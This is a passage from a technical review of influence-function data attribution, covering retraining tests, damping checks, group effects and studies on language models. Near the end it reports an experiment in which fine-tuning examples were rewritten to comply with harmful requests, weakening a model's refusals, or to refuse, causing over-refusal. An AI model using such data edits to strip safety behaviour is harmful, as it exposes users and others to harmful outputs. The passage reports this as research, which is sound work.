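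Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then clipped the derivative during the backward pass, which left training unchanged. All scores became finite, but their LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each value was computed from 12 retrained subsets. A rank correlation over 12 points has a standard error of about 0.3, so neither value is distinguishable from zero or from a moderate correlation. Clipping also changes the derivative, so this result alone does not show that exact scores fail.

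### Short windows of training

The clearer evidence comes from short continuations of training, in which Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint, trained on new blocks and scored only those blocks. For the 86-million-parameter model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and $-0.08$ for 400. Over the longer windows, the exact derivative poorly predicted the effect of removing data. Overflow cannot explain the drop, because at the full run's rate of growth the derivative would increase only five- to sevenfold over 400 steps.

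The terms a first-order score neglects grow roughly with the square of the push, as in Deng and colleagues' estimate. If later steps enlarge a push sevenfold, the error relative to the push's effect also grows about sevenfold. LDS was also lower with smaller batches, down to 0.08 at 64 blocks per step, but smaller batches usually meant more steps, so the experiments do not separate the effect of batch size from that of step count.

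The four main windows used a larger model, with 152 million parameters. Each window lasted 100 steps with 512 blocks per step, and the retraining removed 48 random subsets, each containing 1% of the blocks. The table gives the median and range of the LDS over eight queries.

| Starting step | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
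| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The scores were least accurate when the model was just beginning to solve the problems. The plain gradient product at the starting checkpoint had an LDS between $-0.08$ and 0.21 on the six windows where Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested it, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC. Accurate scores therefore required following the training steps, even over short windows.

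An accurate ranking for one run was almost useless for predicting the ranking for another. Block rankings from runs that used the same blocks but a different batch size, optimiser or damping value correlated at between $-0.01$ and 0.09. Between seeds, the correlation was 0.00 to 0.08. If the correlation between seeds is 0.05, two separate averages over 19 seeds each would correlate at only about 0.5, by the standard formula for averaging independent measurements. Estimating an example's average effect over seeds this way would therefore take a great deal of compute.

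Patterns in the four data formats carried over better. Worked examples and isolated facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, across runs and at both model sizes. However, most windows used one seed, and all four windows in the table came from the same original run. The worked examples also shared their format with the test problems, so their large effects may come partly from the model learning that format.

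These patterns did not show how much a whole format contributed. The average score for each format was small and changed sign between windows. But when Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed all worked examples and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks. Removing an entire format over several epochs is too large a change for a first-order score to predict its effect.

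### Why exact scores succeed in one study and fail in another

MAGIC was nearly perfect in Ilyas and Engstrom's test but failed on the 400-step window. The amount of data removed cannot explain the difference, because both tests removed 1%, as did the successful 100-step windows.

The training recipes differed more. Ilyas and Engstrom used only recipes for which the derivative changes smoothly, and in two of their three tasks they fine-tuned a pretrained model. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained from scratch and found no recipe that both learned arithmetic and gave stable scores over the full run. Their model solved no test problems when they added $10^{-4}$ or more under AdamW's square root, a change that should make training smoother.

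Differences in run length support the same conclusion. Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 trains in minutes on one GPU, while the arithmetic model took more than 30,000 steps. The best windows lasted only 25 to 100 steps and started from checkpoints already trained for many steps, much like Ilyas and Engstrom's workaround for non-smooth training. But a short run does not guarantee accurate scores. In Deng and colleagues' tests, AdamW-influence reached a correlation of only 0.09 after 78 steps from scratch at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, perhaps because of both its approximate curvature and the higher rate.

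For a long pretraining run, the evidence so far supports MAGIC scores only within short windows where retraining has confirmed them. These scores measure how newly added data affect the model over the next hundred steps or so. They do not cover the earlier data that produced the checkpoint or measure how much of the effect remains at the end of training.

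## Checking the scores before relying on them

The MAGIC scores for the 400-step window looked no different from accurate ones until Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues retrained the model. Retraining is the only direct test of a score, but it takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with checks that can rule out bad scores using less. None of these checks has an established threshold for passing, and scores can pass all of them and still be wrong.

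### The gradient at the final parameters

The influence formula assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero. The gradient's length is hard to judge by itself, because it depends on the scale of the loss and of the parameters. Its predicted effect on the query is easier to interpret. Since $\nabla J$ is the average of the examples' gradients,

$$\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal I(z_i),$$

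and the same holds for any other curvature matrix in place of $H$. At a minimum, the scores of the whole training set therefore add up to zero. Otherwise, their average estimates how much the query would still change if training continued, with the sign reversed. If the training loss includes weight decay, the penalty's gradient has to be part of the sum.

Stopping training on the ten numbers at 1.5 instead of 2 made the predicted shifts add up to $-0.5$, which is more than half the size of the largest single shift, $-0.95$.

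If the gradient sum is close to zero, the model may still be at a saddle point, and retraining from scratch may still reach a different minimum. A large sum is not a problem if the scores are meant to approximate the PBRF, which treats the stopping point as optimal.

### The most negative eigenvalue

The Lanczos algorithm can estimate the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue from matrix-vector products on the real training data. For scores based on the damped Hessian, the damping $\lambda$ has to exceed the magnitude of this eigenvalue by a good margin. The inverse gives the corresponding eigenvector direction eleven times the weight of a flat direction when $\lambda$ is only 10% larger than that magnitude, and twice the weight when $\lambda$ is double it.

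Influence scores can still be computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix when the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, but the eigenvalue shows that the model is not at a minimum, so the scores are less likely to match retraining. It is also useful to compare $s^\top Hs$ with $s^\top Gs$, because the eigenvalue alone does not show whether the query depends on the corresponding direction. Neither check detects other minima that a retrained network might reach.

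### The error of the computed product

A solver's output $s$ should satisfy $(G+\lambda I)s=\nabla f$. The remaining error is $e=\nabla f-(G+\lambda I)s$. Computing it on the full training set or a large sample catches diverging solvers and coding mistakes, and also measures how far an EK-FAC answer is from the damped Gauss-Newton one.

The remaining error can be small even when the error in $s$ is large. Suppose the damped curvature is 1 along one direction and 0.001 along another, and the query gradient is $(1, 0.01)$. The correct $s$ is $(1, 10)$. If a solver returns $(1, 0)$, the remaining error is 1% of the gradient's length, but the error in $s$ is over 99% of the correct $s$'s length.

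Because every eigenvalue of $G+\lambda I$ is at least $\lambda$, the error in an example's score is at most $\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert/\lambda$. This bound is often too loose to be useful. A more practical test is to run the solver for twice as many steps and see whether the ranking changes.

This check cannot show whether the right matrix was inverted, and matrix error does not reliably predict how much LDS drops.

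### Stability as the damping changes

The next check is to recompute the scores with damping ten times smaller and ten times larger, then compare the full rankings and the top 20 or so examples. Hong and colleagues did not test damping, but they suggest that future work sweep it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-1}$.

The earlier two-direction example shows why the range matters. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the undamped score was $-3$ and the plain gradient product was 0.96. The damped score is

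$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}-\frac{0.04}{0.01+\lambda},$$

which is $-2.6$ at $\lambda=0.001$, $-1.0$ at 0.01 and $0.5$ at 0.1. It stays positive for all larger values. Someone who tried only 0.1, 1 and 10 would conclude that the sign was stable.

The comparison across damping values should include the plain gradient product. If the influence ranking is nearly the same as the gradient product's at every damping value, the curvature matrix has almost no effect on the ranking. A ranking that changes with $\lambda$ does not show which value is right. An iterative solver also has to run longer as $\lambda$ shrinks.

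### Agreement across seeds and checkpoints

Comparing scores across seeds requires training at least one more model, but no retraining with data removed. If the scores from two seeds correlate at $r$, averages over two separate sets of $k$ seeds should correlate at about $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With $r=0.3$, that is 0.63 for four seeds per set and 0.81 for ten. Low agreement between seeds is a problem when estimating an example's average effect, but it doesn't count against a score that describes one particular run.

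High agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the runs can share the same error.

If scores differ greatly between two checkpoints a few steps apart, a likely cause is an eigenvalue near zero or a weakly damped negative one. Gradual changes over a long stretch of training suggest sensitivity to the order of the training data. For scores that follow the training run, Deng and colleagues' error estimate is another check that doesn't require retraining.

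### Designing a retraining test

The retraining should match the target that the scores are meant to predict. For an average effect over seeds, the test has these steps:

1. Choose the queries, and fix the damping on other queries.
2. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data.
3. Train $R$ models with different seeds on each subset and average their outputs on each query.
4. Compute the LDS from these averages and the summed scores.
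5. Plot the actual changes against the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that the magnitudes are right, which the LDS cannot show.
6. If the plan is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain without them and compare the result with deleting the same number at random.

Leaving out more of the data, up to half, makes the effects easier to detect above the noise between seeds, but it makes the linear approximation much less accurate. If the effects of individual examples add up, leaving out a random fraction $q$ of the data gives total effects whose standard deviation across subsets is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 for half of the data and about 0.1 for 1%. A test that removes 1% therefore needs about 25 times as many seeds to be as precise as one that removes half. Removing half suits tests that average over seeds, and removing 1% suits tests with a fixed seed, such as MAGIC's,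 which have no noise between seeds.

The number of seeds limits how high the LDS can go. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the true effects across subsets and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds. Even perfect scores would then have an expected correlation of only about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(RS^2)}}.$$

If the seed noise is three times the signal, the limit is 0.32 with one seed per subset, 0.73 with ten and 0.92 with 50. A user can estimate this limit by splitting each subset's seeds in half, averaging each half, and correlating the two averages across subsets. If that correlation is $r$, the limit is about $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$, or 0.82 for $r=0.5$. An LDS of 0.5 is close to the highest achievable score if the limit is 0.55, but well below it if the limit is 0.95.

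Hong and colleagues could run 5,000 retrainings per setting only because their networks were tiny. With 100 runs and the same threefold noise, 100 subsets with one seed each are better for detecting whether any association exists. Ten subsets with ten seeds each would give a higher LDS, but its larger sampling error would make it harder to distinguish from zero.

### Noise in the LDS

Even if the scores were unrelated to the retraining results, the rank correlation over $M$ subsets would vary around zero with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{M-1}$.

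| Subsets | Standard error | Approximate 95% range around zero |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | −0.59 to 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.14 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

Averaging over queries reduces the standard error only to a limited extent, because all the queries share the same retrained models. If the errors of any two queries correlate at 0.5, averaging a thousand queries reduces the standard error by only about 30% compared with a single query. A confidence interval should therefore account for the choice of subsets, as the 95% bootstrap intervals of Hong and colleagues do. When two methods use the same subsets, an interval for the difference between their scores is more informative than two separate intervals.

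*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reports an LDS of 0.50 on MNIST, 0.47 on FashionMNIST, 0.46 for a ResNet-50 on photographs of flowers and 0.43 for a vision Transformer on photographs of food. Each figure is an average over 2,000 test images and uses 100 subsets, each containing half of the data. All four are clearly above zero, but the differences between them are too small to show that influence scores work worse on larger models.

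### Why finding bad labels is weaker evidence

Many papers test influence scores by corrupting some labels and checking whether the scores can be used to find them. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) flips 20% of the labels in five text-classification datasets and reports the AUC, the probability that a mislabelled example scores higher than a clean one. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flips labels in MNIST and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and finds that examples with flipped labels tend to have high positive scores for the test images the model misclassifies.

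These tests take little compute and are useful for cleaning data, but gradient size alone can produce a good test result. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. The output error is 0.05 for a clean example and 0.95 for a mislabelled one that the model has not memorised, so the mislabelled example's gradient is about 19 times as long if the inputs are similar. Self-influence grows with the square of the gradient's length, which makes it about 361 times as large. A curvature matrix could therefore be badly wrong and still leave the mislabelled example near the top of the ranking. If the model has memorised the wrong label, the gradient is tiny, and even an accurate matrix may not help find the example.

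The comparison of LiSSA and EK-FAC in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* shows how little one can learn about a solver from such a test. The paper concludes from two error bounds that EK-FAC is much more accurate for large models. But the bound for EK-FAC assumes that its eigenvectors are right and only its eigenvalues are wrong, which may not be true.

The experiment then changed 10% of the labels at random, ranked the training images by self-influence and counted how many of the relabelled images appeared in the top 10% to 50%. On the original MNIST, 16 of the 20 highest-ranked images were mislabelled or ambiguous. This is good evidence that self-influence helps with checking labels. But the text gives no separate detection rates for the two solvers, and even similar rates would not have shown that both inverses were accurate.

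A mislabelling test is more informative if it also ranks the examples by loss, by gradient length and by the plain gradient product. If these rankings do as well as the influence scores, the test provides no evidence that the curvature matrix helps.

### Why scores need not add up for groups

A group's influence score is normally the sum of its members' scores, but the true effect of removing a group often differs from the sum of its members' separate effects. Suppose two of the ten numbers with mean 2 are 11. Removing either one raises the squared loss on a test value of 5 by 3.5, so the two separate increases sum to 7. Removing both moves the mean to $-0.25$ and raises the loss by 9.3. The influence estimate is 2.7 for each and 5.4 for the pair.

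Part of the gap comes from error in the predicted parameter change. Removing a group of training examples also removes its contribution to the curvature, which the influence function ignores. If the loss is quadratic and the group supplies a fraction $c$ of the curvature along some direction, the true shift in that direction is $1/(1-c)$ times the predicted shift. A set of near-duplicates might make up 1% of the data but supply 90% of the curvature in a direction they share, and the estimate would then be a tenth of the true shift.

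Hong and colleagues cite *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that predicted group effects can have a high rank correlation with the true effects and still have large absolute errors. A group estimate may therefore be good enough for choosing between groups but too small to predict the effect of removing one.

The other part of the gap comes from approximating the query as linear. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a second-order term for it. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ be the shift for example $i$, $u_S$ the sum of the shifts in group $S$, and $H_f$ the Hessian of the query. The predicted change on removing the group is

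$$\frac1n\nabla f^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}u_S^\top H_fu_S.$$

For the two 11s, the second term raises the estimate from 5.4 to 7.0. The remaining 2.3 is the error in the parameter shift, which this method does not correct.

The second term is a sum over pairs of examples. In logistic regression, each pair contributes the product of the two prediction errors and a measure of how similar the inputs are. Two similar examples are therefore redundant when added to the training data if they have the same label, but if their labels differ, their combined benefit is greater than the sum of their separate scores.

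The paper tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. For each combination it used 50 groups, each made up of a random training example and its nearest neighbours in the model's predictions, usually 400 examples in all. The rank correlation between summed scores and retraining results was strong on MNIST but near zero on the hardest combinations. Adding the second-order term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. The groups were chosen to be difficult for additive scores, so the improvement would probably be smaller for random subsets.

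Selecting data by additive scores can also hurt performance. The paper fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. The average result across seven tasks was 57.3 when the examples were those with the highest additive scores, 63.0 when they were chosen at random, and 66.9 when the selection used the interaction term. In smaller tests on MNIST, when few examples were selected, those with the highest additive scores came from only a few digit classes, so examples that were useful individually repeated the same information.

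### What has been checked on language models

People most want influence scores for large language models, where retraining tests are hardest. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, first applied the method at that scale in 2023, using EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues say it concluded from a qualitative analysis that surface features drive the scores more than meaning does. Reading the top-ranked examples can suggest what affects a score, but not what the model would have learned without those examples.

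Later evidence is mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported negative results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). According to the summary by Luo, Wang and colleagues in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), upweighting or removing the highest-scoring examples often had little advantage over doing the same to random ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an EK-FAC study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting the answer to a factual question appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

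Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test, comparing models trained with and without the sentences containing a chosen property. The training sets contained up to 5.6 billion tokens, and the linguistic queries were pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept only the queries that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. They then ranked the training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence in a pair than the incorrect one.

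The three methods tested were the plain gradient product, K-FAC and TrackStar, which builds its matrix from the outer products of compressed gradients from both the training data and the queries. The table shows the best result of the three for the largest models, as the share of the top ten sentences that contained the property. BM25 is a keyword search that does not use the model.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
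|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best of the three for the grammatical properties but came second to TrackStar for facts. Keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly, presumably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun.

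A sentence without the property may still be a valid result. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn which pronoun follows "the boy hurt". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this artefact to rescaling the gradients to unit length, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text.

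The results for facts also depend on a noisy choice of queries. On the mixed corpus, the full model knew 52 facts that the filtered model did not, but accuracy over the 601 facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 facts, so the filtered model must have known about 30 facts that the full model did not. On Wikipedia the corresponding numbers are 261 and about 160. With one seed per model, some of the facts that seemed to depend on the removed sentences may have changed by chance, and no attribution method could be expected to find sentences responsible for those changes.

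The test shows whether the scores find relevant text, but it does not measure the effect of removing the top-ranked sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues also tuned few of the methods' settings. Even at this size, repeating the experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

### Rewriting influential examples

Luo and colleagues asked whether high-scoring examples are more useful when someone changes their content. They fine-tuned four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples that most encouraged or discouraged abstention (declining to answer an unanswerable question). They took 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking and deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Every run used the same data order, and the controls applied the same changes to random examples.

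Deleting or doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights showed no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

A second experiment tested refusal of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. A first-order influence score predicts that deleting an example and doubling its weight will have equal and opposite effects. On one benchmark, the unmodified model scored 0.792, compared with 0.784 after deleting the examples that most encouraged refusal and 0.779 after doubling their weight. Deleting random examples gave 0.763, so neither change can be distinguished from noise.

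Rewriting the same examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.334, but rewriting random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346. The ranking made a clearer difference on another benchmark, where the score was 0.416 with the ranked examples and 0.631 with random ones. Rewriting the ranked examples to refuse also made the model refuse too often, which lowered its score on a test of harmless prompts from 0.516 to 0.252.

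Rewriting can have a larger effect because it adds a new gradient as well as removing the old one. To first order, replacing example $z$ with $\tilde z$ shifts the parameters by

$$\frac1nH^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z)-\nabla L(\tilde z)\big).$$

If the model already fits $z$ well, its gradient is small and deleting it does little, but a response that the model finds unlikely can have a large gradient. (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* prints this formula for correcting labels with the two gradients swapped, which moves the parameters the wrong way. Correcting an 11 to a 1 among the ten numbers should lower the mean by 1, and the swapped version raises it by 1.)

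Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting examples does not test what an influence score predicts. Their results suggest that the scores can locate examples relevant to a behaviour, which is useful for choosing examples to edit. The results do not support deleting examples because of their scores.

### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores over the whole training set do not add up to roughly zero | Training stopped early | Use the PBRF as the target, or a method that follows the training run |
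| An example has a negative self-score | Negative curvature | Switch to the Gauss-Newton matrix, or raise the damping well above the most negative eigenvalue's magnitude |
| The ranking changes when the solver runs longer | Flat directions have not converged | Run more steps, or start from EK-FAC and correct it iteratively |
| Signs or rankings change with the damping | Flat directions dominate the scores | Choose the damping by retraining, or from the length of training |
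| The ranking matches the plain gradient product at every damping value | Damping is too heavy, or too few examples went into the curvature matrix | Lower the damping or use more examples; if nothing changes, use the cheaper product |
| Rankings differ between seeds | The effect depends on the run, or the scores are noisy | Average over seeds, or limit the claim to one run |
| An example's score changes sign between distant checkpoints | Order-sensitive behaviour | Score each stage separately, or follow the training run |
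| The scores find bad labels but have a low LDS | Gradient size alone identifies the bad labels | Use the scores only for checking labels |
| The LDS is good for random subsets but poor for groups of similar examples | Effects within the group do not add up | Add the interaction term, or retrain without the group |
| Deleting top-ranked examples has no more effect than deleting random ones | The scores are inaccurate, or the effect is smaller than the noise | Repeat with more seeds, and do not delete data because of the scores until the difference is clear |
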